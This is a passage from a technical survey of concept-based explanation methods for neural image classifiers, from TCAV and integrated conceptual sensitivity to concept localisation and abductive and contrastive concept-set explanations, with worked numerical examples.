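They also propose a class-level score, TCAR, which is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie inside the region. TCAR tracked the true share of examples that show the concept more closely than Kim and colleagues' TCAV score did, with correlations of 1.00 versus 0.60 on digits, 0.99 versus 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 versus 0.52 on birds.

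This comparison favours TCAR because it scores methods on how well they measure how often the concept is present. For example, Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as an error that TCAV links American crows to yellow wings, but a network's crow score could depend on yellow even if no crow is yellow. TCAR is better evidence that a layer encodes a concept, but it can't show that the output depends on the concept, because TCAR doesn't involve h and would stay the same even if the class scores didn't depend on it.

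### From a direction to a class score

To test for use, Kim and colleagues combine the CAV with the gradient of the class score. For an image x and a class k, the conceptual sensitivity is

Sₖ(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · **v**

where hₖ is the score, not the probability, that h computes for class k. The dot product combines the gradient's slopes into a single slope along the CAV. If it is positive, a very small step towards the concept raises the class score.

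An error in the CAV carries over into this number. Suppose the class score in the stripes example is a₂, so it depends on brightness and not on stripes. Its gradient is (0, 1), and the dot product with the pattern-based CAV, (1, 0), is correctly zero. The classifier's CAV, scaled to length one, is (0.77, −0.64), which gives a sensitivity of −0.64. Stripes would then falsely appear to lower the score of every image in the class.

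The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity:

TCAVₖ = (number of images in class k with Sₖ(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

If the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 43 of 50 zebra photographs, the score is 0.86. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes, so 0.86 doesn't mean that stripes account for 86% of the prediction. If the 43 positive sensitivities were all 0.01 and the other seven were −5, the score would still be 0.86, although the average sensitivity would be about −0.7. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the sizes instead, and a later measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity, does so for single predictions.

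The method gave plausible results on two widely used image classifiers. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and the concept "female" for aprons, although the networks had not been trained to predict any of these concepts. These results are only weak evidence that the method works, because nobody knows what the networks depend on.

Pahde and colleagues ran a stricter test with computer-generated birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular beak or pair of wings, and all other parts varied at random. A network could learn the classes only from the defining parts, so the TCAV scores for those parts should be far from 0.5, the score for a concept with no consistent effect. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based CAVs gave less extreme scores. On ResNet18 all the methods reached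 the maximum distance from 0.5, so the results for that network don't show which method is better. Only the distance was measured, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1.

### Testing a score against chance

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV, and a meaningless CAV can still have an extreme TCAV score. For example, when h is linear, as it is for the last layer before the class scores, the gradient is the same for every image. The sensitivity is then also the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and a random vector has about an even chance of either.

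Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random negative images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. The test removed some suspicious results, such as one suggesting that dots were important for zebras in one layer of a network.

This test may still be too easy to pass. If the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is only 0.009 and the result is highly significant, even though 0.53 is a tiny effect. The runs also share the same concept images, so if someone used a fixed folder of random pictures as the "concept", any accidental feature of those pictures would influence all 500 vectors and could push the scores in the same direction.

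Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the t-test on pairs that should be unrelated, such as colours and the class "apron", or textures and "great white shark". All of these concepts were significant under the t-test. They propose a permutation test instead, which repeatedly shuffles the labels of the concept images and trains a vector on the shuffled labels to show what scores arise by chance. The p-value is the share of these vectors whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. If 10 of 500 are, the p-value is 0.02.

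With the permutation test, the false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and it fell to zero after correction for multiple tests. Pfau and colleagues chose the unrelated pairs by intuition, so some of the apparent false positives could be real effects. Kim and colleagues had already found that the apron class was sensitive to one unexpected concept. Still, a test that every concept passes can't filter out irrelevant ones, and comparing with meaningless vectors is safer.

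### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues provided the first evidence that TCAV scores can track what a network uses. They trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and compared the networks' TCAV scores with an approximate ground truth. They also showed people heat maps of these networks.

Four networks were trained, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" written at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". Each network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both, and noisier captions made the object more useful by comparison.

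Kim and colleagues took their ground truth from each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which stays high only if the network can recognise the object. They trained one CAV for the object on ordinary pictures of the class, and another for the caption on captioned pictures with all the other pixels shuffled.

All four networks classified cabs with high accuracy without captions, and each had a higher TCAV score for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. As the captions became noisier, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object both rose. The cucumber result is more convincing because the score changed along with the networks' behaviour. A method that always ranked objects above captions would have passed only the cab test.

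However, the ground truth is only approximate. A network that is accurate without captions can classify images from the object alone, but it might still use a caption when there is one. The comparison also relies on the general shape of the results for two classes and four networks, so it can show that the score moves in the right direction but not how large an error to expect. Captions are also unusually easy to separate from the rest of a picture. A CAV is most likely to point in the wrong direction when concepts are harder to separate, such as stripes and brightness, or a fish and the angler holding it.

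## How much one prediction owes to a concept, and where the concept is

Conceptual sensitivity is a slope, so it describes how a class output would change with slightly more of a concept. But someone who asks about a single photograph usually wants to know how much of the output comes from the concept already in it. A slope can be badly misleading about that, especially for the images that a model classifies most confidently.

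### Why the slope misleads

Suppose a class score equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a), where the activation a measures stripes. The score rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A zebra photograph with a = 2 already has the maximum score, so slightly more stripes would not change it. This is called saturation. The slope at that point is 0, so the photograph's sensitivity to stripes is zero, even though removing the stripes would lower the score to 0.

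A probability can level off while the score is still changing. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.002 when p is 0.998. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using the score, but a score can also level off, as the stripes example shows.

A high sensitivity is ambiguous too, because it doesn't show how far the output would move. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that the output could rise from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. For single predictions, they propose integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) instead.

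### Adding up the slopes from a baseline

ICS builds on integrated gradients, a method for making heat maps. The user picks a baseline, which stands for an input with no information. The program then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image and averages the slopes along the way, so it includes the stretch where the output was still rising. ICS does this with the activations of one layer and keeps only the part that lies along the CAV:

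ICS = ((**a** − **a**′) · **v**) × ∫₀¹ ∇h(**a**′ + α(**a** − **a**′)) · **v** dα

Here **a** is the image's activation vector, **a**′ is the baseline's, **v** is the CAV scaled to length one, and h is the class probability. The first factor is the distance from the baseline to the image in the concept direction. The integral is the average slope of h in that direction along the path. An ICS of 0.37 attributes 37 percentage points of the class probability to the concept direction, relative to the baseline.

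Schrouff and colleagues try several baselines, including these:

- **Black image.** The baseline is the activation vector of an all-black picture.
- **Concept-forgetting.** The program subtracts a fixed amount of the concept direction, so **a**′ = **a** − λ**v**, where the user chooses λ.
- **Concept-occluding.** The program subtracts just enough to reach the boundary of the concept classifier, so **a**′ = **a** − (**v** · **a** + b)**v**, where b is the classifier's constant.

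With the last two, the path runs exactly along **v**. Distance times average slope is then simply the total change in the output, and the integral disappears:

ICS = h(**a**) − h(**a**′)

This takes two runs through the later part of the network and no gradients. The result is the predicted probability minus what it would be with the concept direction reduced. On the classifier's boundary, though, the concept is undecided rather than absent. If an image starts on the "no" side of the boundary, the occluding baseline adds some of the concept, and ICS then measures how much lacking the concept lowers or raises the predicted probability.

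### A worked example

In this example, a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. The CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the concept classifier's constant is −0.7. The class probability is the logistic function of 3a₁ + a₂ − 2, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−(3a₁ + a₂ − 2))).

Image A has activations (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0, so the probability is 0.50. The score's slope along the CAV is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and multiplying by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives a sensitivity of 0.65. The concept classifier's output is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0, so image A is already on the boundary. The occluding baseline is therefore the image itself, and image A's ICS is 0.

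Image B has activations (2, 2), a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Its sensitivity is only 0.006 because the probability is already close to 1. The concept classifier's output is 1.2 + 1.6 − 0.7 = 2.1, so the occluding baseline is (2, 2) − 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.74, 0.32). The probability at that baseline is 0.63, so the ICS is much larger than the sensitivity, at about 0.37.

The concept matters about a hundred times more for image A than for image B when measured by sensitivity, but it matters only for B when measured by ICS with the occluding baseline. Sensitivity describes the effect of adding a little more of the concept, which would raise the probability for A and barely change it for B. ICS describes the effect of removing what is already there, which would lower the probability for B. If we used the score instead of the probability, the sensitivity would be 2.6 for both images,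 and the ICS would still be zero for A and positive for B.

The baseline matters just as much. The last two rows of this table repeat the calculation with a forgetting baseline of λ = 1 and with a black image whose activations are assumed to be (0, 0).

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Conceptual sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| ICS, concept-occluding | 0 | 0.37 |
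| ICS, concept-forgetting (λ = 1) | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ICS, black image | 0.35 | 0.80 |

With λ = 1, the order reverses again. Subtracting one unit of the concept isn't enough to bring the prediction for image B down from its ceiling, so the saturation problem returns. A very large λ causes the opposite error. With λ = 100, the ICS of image B would be 0.998, and it would be nearly the same even if the CAV were at 87 degrees to the gradient and so had almost nothing to do with the class. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge both risks and leave the choice of λ to future work.

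### Why the parts don't add up

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. ICS doesn't satisfy completeness because it measures only one direction.

In the example, moving from the black image to image B raises the probability by 0.88. The concept's ICS is 0.80, and the direction perpendicular to the CAV accounts for the other 0.08. Suppose a second concept has the CAV (0.8, 0.6). Its ICS is 0.92, more than the entire change, because the direction perpendicular to this CAV contributes −0.04. The two scores add up to 1.72. The concepts' directions overlap, so ICS counts much of the same change twice.

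An ICS is therefore not a share of the prediction, so we cannot add the values for "stripes" and "horse shape" to find how much the two explain together. Measuring the joint effect of several concepts requires a method that removes them together.

### The coloured bars

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on noisy black images, each containing one red or green bar that was either horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to predict the bar's orientation. Colour was independent of orientation, so it didn't help with the task.

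The network classified every test image correctly, and colour barely affected its predictions. Its output probability differed by only 0.0011 on average between red and green versions of the same bars. The network still encoded colour at all three layers, where a linear classifier could separate red from green perfectly on new images.

Under the TCAV test, colour was significant in two of the three layers. Sensitivity to colour was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. With a black image as the baseline, the ICS for colour was close to zero. In the examples Schrouff and colleagues show, the ICS for orientation is near 0.5 for vertical bars and near −0.5 for horizontal ones.

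A formula they derive for the last layer of a two-class model helps to explain the difference. If the baseline is the nearest point where the model is undecided, then

ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights that produce the class score. A CAV for an irrelevant concept is rarely at exactly 90 degrees to those weights. At 87 degrees, cos²θ is 0.003, so the ICS is at most about 0.001. But the TCAV score at this layer is still 0 or 1, as it is for any CAV.

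Because the cosine is squared, a CAV that is 60 degrees off from being trained on too few images would shrink a relevant concept's ICS to a quarter of what it should be. Schrouff and colleagues got very small values in wide early layers of large networks, and they suspect poor CAVs. A low ICS alone therefore doesn't show whether the concept is irrelevant or the CAV is bad.

The bars also show how hard it is to find a baseline without information. The network's probability of "vertical" was 62% for a black image but 100% for a white one. Starting from white, a vertical bar can't raise that probability, so its ICS should be near zero even though its orientation determines the label. Images of random noise were no better, since the network confidently classified each one as vertical or horizontal. The gap between the relevant and irrelevant concepts was fairly stable across baselines on this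 dataset, but not on larger networks. When Schrouff and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, only one of which had to recognise backpacks, the difference in ICS at the last layer was 0.18 with a black image, 0.05 with an undecided baseline and 0.75 with a forgetting baseline of λ = 100. An ICS therefore means little without its baseline, and values from different baselines aren't comparable.

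The results look sensible on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the right answer. In three hand-picked zebra pictures, the ICS for "striped" rose as the camera got closer and the ICS for "horse" fell. For the class "basketball", the TCAV scores for the ball, hoop, floor and jersey were all 1, while ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop. TCAV scores for perceived gender and race were 0.85 and 0.91, but their ICS values were no different from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model is unbiased. Their point about poor CAVs supports this warning, because the classifier for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the hoop.

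Subtracting a concept's direction from a model's activations also differs from removing the concept from the image, because activations on the other side of the concept boundary can still come from an image that contains the concept. Schrouff and colleagues constructed an image that looked identical to the original but whose activations lay on the opposite side of the boundary. The concept classifier's output flipped, while the model's prediction stayed the same.

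### From a direction to a place in the image

An ICS for "person" is easier to believe if the network detects the person in the right part of the image. In a convolutional network, each position in a layer's grid corresponds to a region of the image, so a program can check this by measuring how far the activations at each position point towards the concept.

An ordinary CAV isn't ideal for locating a concept. Nicolson et al. showed that it can represent striped objects on the right of the frame instead of striped objects in general. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes that it is hard to locate a concept when the training labels only cover whole images. Net2Vec avoids this problem by training on single positions, but it requires outlines of the concept.

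A simple alternative is to cut the image into pieces and score each one. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues did this in *HuTCH* to teach volunteers to tell bees from wasps. An expert marked regions that showed hair, for bees, or a "pinch-waist", for wasps, and the program trained a CAV for each. For a new photograph, it runs overlapping rectangles through the network and highlights those whose activations best match the CAV. They compared the highlighted rectangles with the expert's markings on 120 photographs, using intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. The average IoU was 0.31 for the two best rectangles and 0.19 for a heat map of the prediction. The comparison is a little unfair to the heat map, because the expert marked hair and waists, and the network may have classified the insects by something else.

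### Visual-TCAV

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, locate the concept and estimate its contribution with the same vector. They compute the CAV as a difference of averages, like the pattern-based CAV, then average it over all positions. This leaves one weight pᵢ for each channel, or feature map, which is the grid of values that one filter produces. The concept map is a weighted sum of the image's feature maps **F**ᵢ, with negative values set to zero:

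**M** = max(0, Σᵢ pᵢ **F**ᵢ)

The program then rescales the map using the user's examples. A value of 1 means the position responds as strongly as the active areas of typical concept images, and 0 means it responds no more than negative images do. Without this step, every image would have a bright spot somewhere, even if the concept was absent.

To estimate the contribution, the program applies integrated gradients to the layer, with all-zero activations as the baseline and the class score as the output. It keeps the positive contributions and rescales them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose score rose most from the baseline and to less for other classes. It then multiplies each contribution by its channel's weight, ignoring negative weights, and by the concept map's value at that position, and adds up the results. A contribution counts fully only if it comes from a channel that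 responds to the concept, at a position where the network detects the concept.

De Santis and colleagues tested this on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, some with a tag (a coloured square containing C, T or Z) pasted in at a random place. They trained five networks, varying the share of training images with tags from 0% to 100%. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on images with the wrong tag.

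As tags became more common in training, accuracy on the wrongly tagged images fell, and the attributions generally gave less importance to the objects and more to the C and T tags. TCAV scores didn't reflect this change, staying high for both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags. The ground truth is only approximate, as in the similar caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the networks varied enough to make this a fair test of whether the method tracks importance.

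The program had placed the tags, so De Santis and colleagues also knew exactly where each one was. In the network trained entirely on tagged images, the overlap between the map and the tag was 0.43 for C and 0.45 for T, measured with a version of IoU for maps without sharp edges. Perfect overlap would be 1, but the grids are coarse, with as few as 7 × 7 positions. On images without the tag, the maps were almost blank.

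For the Z tag, the map was blank and the overlap was zero. The network had learned to classify an image as a zebra whenever it contained neither a C nor a T, so it did not need to recognise the Z and apparently did not encode it, even though the tag was in the image.

The choice of baseline affected these attributions less than it affected ICS. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the all-zero activations with average activations or random noise, the attributions changed by less than 0.03 on average, and the images kept nearly the same order. This may be partly because the rescaling removes differences in overall size. Like ICS values, the attributions of several concepts can't simply be added together, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

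### CE-FAM

Visual-TCAV needs example images. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, start with words. Their program goes through these steps:

1. It averages the activations of every channel in several layers and trains a small network to predict CLIP's image vector from them. The classifier itself doesn't change.
2. For a concept such as "blue feather", it compares the predicted vector with CLIP's text vector, which gives a concept score.
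3. It computes the slope of the concept score with respect to each channel and uses these slopes as weights to combine the feature maps. The result is one map of the concept for each layer.
4. It replaces the most important channels with a neutral value, one at a time, and measures how far the concept score falls. The layer with the largest fall supplies the map.
5. It replaces channels again and measures how far the class probability falls. This is the concept's contribution.

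Kuroki and Yamasaki scored the maps against outlines in the Broden dataset. Their measure is 0 for a random region and 1 for the best possible one, and they count a map as a hit if it scores above 0.5. When CE-FAM chose one map per concept for a ResNet-50, 15% were hits. Two earlier methods, which link a concept to single channels, reached 10% and 5%. When they kept the best of four candidate maps for each method, CE-FAM's hit rate rose to 25%. In that easier test, its hit rate was 44% for objects, 19% for parts of objects and 11% for colours.

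CE-FAM beat its competitors on average, but most of its maps missed the concept. On another dataset, where all the concepts were ImageNet objects, 74% of its maps were hits, so a map of "fish" is much more likely to be right than a map of "fin". Kuroki and Yamasaki had no ground truth for the concepts' contributions, so they could only check whether examples looked reasonable. In a photograph of a tench, for example, masking the channels for "fish" greatly reduced the class probability.

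### Transformers concentrate the signal in a few patches

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and compute an activation vector for each. The patches exchange information through a step called attention, so, as De Santis and colleagues point out, a patch's vector can hold evidence from elsewhere in the image. A concept detected in that vector may therefore lie outside the patch.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each patch's vector points in a concept's direction. Most patches that show a concept are hard to distinguish from patches that don't. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the patches inside a concept's outline scored higher than 98% of patches from images without the concept. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the map for "person" highlighted the same area as the map for "animal", though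 the photograph showed no person.

The reliable signal was in a small group of extremely active patches, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators. Most images that contained the concept had at least one, so the simplest test for a concept is to check whether the most active patch exceeds a threshold. With Llama 3.2 Vision on the COCO photographs, this test reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all patches and 0.69 for asking the model directly. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found. Detection was usually best when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of the patches that show the concept. Lowering the threshold found more of those patches but also admitted more patches that don't show the concept.

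They explain this with a simplified model of attention. In this model, if part of a layer both reads a concept direction and writes along it, the gap between two patches' concept activations grows by a factor of 1 + cV per layer, where c depends on how strongly that part reads and writes the concept, and V is the spread of the activations it attends to. If a few patches already have much higher activations than the rest, the gaps among those few grow fastest. After enough layers their activations would even out again, but real models seem to stop before that. Goldberg and colleagues found such parts for every concept and model they studied, and disabling them shrank the gaps more than disabling random parts did.

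Goldberg and colleagues also use this result to improve the maps. They average the SuperActivators in an image and use that average as the target, instead of a general concept vector. A standard heat-map method then highlights the parts of the image that make its patches resemble the target. On COCO with Llama 3.2 Vision, this matched or improved the overlap with human outlines for all nine heat-map methods they tried. The maps also did better when they added or removed the highlighted patches, but they measured similarity to the concept target and not a class prediction, so this is evidence about where the model encodes the concept.

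Researchers disagree about how far the problem of locating concepts in an image has been solved for transformers. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) builds concept vectors for them but treats locating a concept in a single image as an open problem. CE-FAM produces maps for a vision transformer, and these were hits 78% of the time for ImageNet objects and 19% of the time for the broader concepts in Broden.

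### Does the right location show that the model used the concept?

A concept map, like the accuracy of a concept classifier, is computed without the class scores. The map for "spotted" is the same whether we ask about the class "dalmatian" or "ox", so a correct map is evidence only that the network encodes the concept.

If a map of where the concept is overlaps with a heat map of the prediction, that does not show that the concept mattered. In the coloured-bars example, recolouring the bar has almost no effect on the orientation network's output. Yet the network would seem to rely on red, because a perfect map of "red" and a good heat map for the network would both cover the bar, and blanking those pixels would ruin the prediction.

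The same problem affects the test in ConEx. Elisha and colleagues blank out the region where a concept's map is brightest and compute

(p − p′) / p

where p is the class probability before and p′ the probability after. This does test whether the prediction depends on the region. But if the region is a yellow beak, blanking it removes the yellow, the beak's shape and its texture together. A golf ball's dimples and its roundness share a region too, so the test cannot separate them.

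Visual-TCAV can give different attributions to two concepts in the same place, which is its main advantage over a map alone. For example, when a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", the attribution for "spotted" was more than half of the score for that class. De Santis and colleagues checked such attributions by subtracting a concept's direction from the last layer's activations in steps and recording the class score. In a ResNet-50, restoring the top-ranked concept added an average of 4.2 to the class score across the steps, compared with 0.5 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The ranking therefore agrees with the measured effects. But the attribution and the test use the same vector, so both will be wrong if that vector represents something other than spots.

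The numbers also seem to matter more than the maps to readers of the explanations. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-5 judge from an explanation whether a network relied on the tag or the object. GPT-5 was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV and 72% or less with two kinds of heat map. The Visual-TCAV explanations included each concept's attribution, so GPT-5 could often have answered by comparing two numbers.

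Changing the image itself gives more direct evidence. A ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, and CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow areas, the label changed to indigo bunting, which shows that those areas caused the error. Recolouring them blue would better test whether the colour itself caused it.

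A concept map is more informative when it highlights the wrong place than when it highlights the right one. If the map for "person" in a tench photograph covers the fish, the CAV probably represents something that anglers and fish share in the training images, and a high ICS for that CAV is no evidence that the network relies on people. If the map covers the angler, the ICS is worth taking seriously, but someone still has to test whether the network relies on people by changing the angler and leaving the fish as it is.

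## Which sets of concepts keep or change a prediction

Suppose a model labels a photograph "ship" if it detects either sea or a harbour, and the photograph shows both. Erasing either concept from the activations leaves the other, so the label stays the same. A method that removes one concept at a time, such as ICS with the concept-occluding baseline, would score both concepts near zero, even though the label depends only on them.

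Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller expects tests that remove one part of a network at a time to miss such causes, but also points out that causes in a network usually add up, so each still measurably affects a score. The label, however, changes only when another class's score becomes the highest, so two concepts that both raise the ship score can look irrelevant to the label when tested separately.

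### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

The obvious remedy is to test sets of concepts. Canizales and colleagues start with a vocabulary, which is a fixed list of concepts, and define two kinds of set for a given image:

- An **abductive explanation** is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, no matter which of the other concepts the program erases.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while all the others stay.

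"Smallest" means that the set stops working if we remove any of its concepts, so one image can have several explanations of different lengths. The ship photograph has two abductive explanations, {sea} and {harbour}, and one contrastive explanation, {sea, harbour}. The definitions come from earlier work on formal explanations, which applied them to low-level features such as pixels.

An explanation can also include a concept with negative strength. Canizales and colleagues centre their vectors on the average image, so a negative strength means roughly that the image shows less of the concept than usual. For example, one abductive explanation for "car" is a low strength of "flight". Erasing a concept with negative strength sets its strength to zero, which in effect adds some of the concept.

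### Three ways to erase a concept

The program erases concepts in CLIP's space, using concept vectors made from words. It then maps the edited vector back to the classifier's space and runs the classifier's last layer to get a label. Canizales and colleagues compare three ways to erase concepts.

**Orthogonal erasure**, or Ortho, is their own method. It looks for the vector closest to the original that has a score of zero for every erased concept and an unchanged score for every other concept in the vocabulary. The solution is

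**r** = **e** − C G⁺ (Cᵀ**e** − **t**)

where **e** is the image's vector, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and **t** lists the target scores. G = CᵀC contains the dot products between concept vectors, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which exists even when some concept vectors are combinations of others.

Suppose the vector for "sea" is (1, 0), the vector for "boat" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image's vector is (2, 1). Both concepts have a score of 2. Subtracting the sea component would give (0, 1) and lower the boat score to 0.8, because the two concepts overlap. Ortho gives (0, 2.5), which keeps the boat score at 2 but raises the second number from 1 to 2.5.

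**Sparse decomposition** comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It approximates the image's vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the objective as

minimise ‖**e** − C**w**‖² + λ‖**w**‖₁

where the second term pushes most of the weights to zero. To erase a concept, the program sets its weight to zero and adds up the rest. Without the penalty, the image in the example is 1.25 times "sea" plus 1.25 times "boat", so erasing "sea" leaves (0.75, 1). This vector still has a sea score of 0.75, because "boat" itself points partly towards "sea".

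**LEACE** learns from images with and without the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for both groups of images. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

**r** = **e** − W⁺PW(**e** − **ē**)

Here **ē** is the average vector, W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

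In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, stripes affected only the first activation, while brightness affected both. LEACE measures the stripes with the best classifier's weights, (1, −0.83), but subtracts them along the concept direction, (1, 0). If half the images are striped, a striped image with activations (1.6, 0.6) becomes (1.0, 0.6). Setting the first activation to zero would also have removed the effect of brightness on that activation.

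The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a curved boundary might still separate the two groups. Like the pattern-based CAV, LEACE picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept. If most photographs with sea show ships, erasing "sea" could change the label a model assigns, even if the model ignores the sea. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, but Canizales and colleagues did not test it.

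### A three-concept example

Suppose the vocabulary is sea, harbour and mast, which add 3, 2 and 2 points to a ship score. The label is "ship" if the total is at least 3. With only three concepts we can check every combination:

| Concepts kept | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Other |
| Harbour | 2 | Other |
| Mast | 2 | Other |
| Sea | 3 | Ship |
| Harbour, mast | 4 | Ship |
| Sea, harbour | 5 | Ship |
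| Sea, mast | 5 | Ship |
| All three | 7 | Ship |

The abductive explanations are {sea} and {harbour, mast}. Erasing any single concept leaves the label unchanged, but erasing {sea, harbour} or {sea, mast} leaves only 2 points, so these two pairs are the contrastive explanations.

Each abductive explanation shares at least one concept with each contrastive one. If some pair shared none, we could erase the contrastive set and leave the abductive set intact, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other.

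Canizales and colleagues adapt a search algorithm that uses this link to find both kinds together. On the ship example, it could run as follows:

1. The program tries keeping nothing, and the label changes. Erasing all three concepts is therefore enough to change it. The program takes concepts out of that set for as long as erasing the rest still changes the label, and ends with {sea, mast}, a contrastive explanation.
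2. It picks a minimal hitting set of {sea, mast}, such as {sea}. Keeping only sea preserves the label, so {sea} is an abductive explanation.
3. It needs a new candidate that doesn't contain {sea}, so it tries {mast}. The label changes, which leads to the second contrastive explanation, {sea, harbour}.
4. The only remaining way to hit both contrastive sets without using sea is {harbour, mast}. This preserves the label, so it is the second abductive explanation, and the search ends.

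Finding the smallest hitting set is hard in general, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. Canizales and colleagues also exhaustively search sets of up to two concepts, and their third procedure tests explanations found for one image on similar images.

### The monotonicity assumption

If an abductive explanation contains 10 of 300 concepts, the prediction must stay the same for all 2²⁹⁰ ways of keeping or erasing the others, which is too many to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the last part of the model is monotonic, meaning that if the model still gives the original label with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes the label. The program then needs only one forward pass, with every concept outside the set erased.

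The assumption fails when a concept lowers the label's score. Suppose the ship photograph also shows a forest, which subtracts 2 points. With only the sea kept, the score is 3 and the label is "ship", so {sea} passes the quick check. But restoring the forest lowers the score to 1, so {sea} is not sufficient under the full definition.

To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took common explanations, added ten random concepts one at a time, and checked whether each enlarged set still worked. Enlarged abductive explanations still worked in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the model and the images. The lowest figure was for a ResNet18 that mistook rivers for cropland. They argue that the test concentrates on the hardest cases, where nearly everything is erased, and that random combinations would give higher rates because they leave the activations closer to the original. That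 is a fair defence of the test, but sets that fail almost half of these checks, as the ResNet18's did, don't guarantee that the prediction will hold.

They also prove that the definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't need the assumption, but the search still does because it shrinks a set by removing one concept at a time. Suppose erasing {sea} alone changes the label, and so does erasing all three concepts, but erasing any two doesn't. The search then stops at three concepts and misses {sea}.

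### What the experiments found

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers: CLIP, two ResNet18 networks and two VGG19 networks. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. To build the concept vocabularies, they started from common words in photo captions, removed near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, and kept the concepts with the strongest average activations. This left 150 concepts for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet18.

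They grouped images by how the model labelled them, such as "correctly labelled car" or "truck labelled as something else", with up to 700 images per group. They then counted how many images in the group each explanation applied to.

- **Generalisation.** They split each group at random and compared the most common explanations in the two halves. These overlapped in most cases, which is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of possible sets. It shows that the procedure is consistent, but an error in a concept vector would affect both halves in the same way.
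- **Coverage.** In the four main groups, at least one erasure method could explain every image with five or fewer explanations, and the next best needed at most ten. The groups included only images whose label changed when the program erased the whole vocabulary, so these figures leave out predictions that rested on something else.
- **Length.** Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. Most explanations had eight concepts or fewer.
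- **Plausibility.** Gemini 3 Pro judged which concepts were relevant to each class. Fully plausible explanations outnumbered fully implausible ones, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. One common explanation for CLIP's "ship" label was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}.
- **Run time.** The hitting-set search took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images with Ortho or sparse decomposition, or less than a second per image. With LEACE it often ran past the 10-hour limit, because each new set of concepts required a new calculation.

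A single image can have thousands of explanations. With Ortho, one ResNet18's predictions for correctly labelled cars had an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. For lakes that a VGG19 labelled as pasture, the average was over 10,000 abductive explanations. Canizales and colleagues say an analyst needs to read only the few that cover most of the images in a group. Those few help with questions about a class, but they are less useful for one disputed photograph, because the explanation that applies to the most other images isn't necessarily the best one for that photograph.

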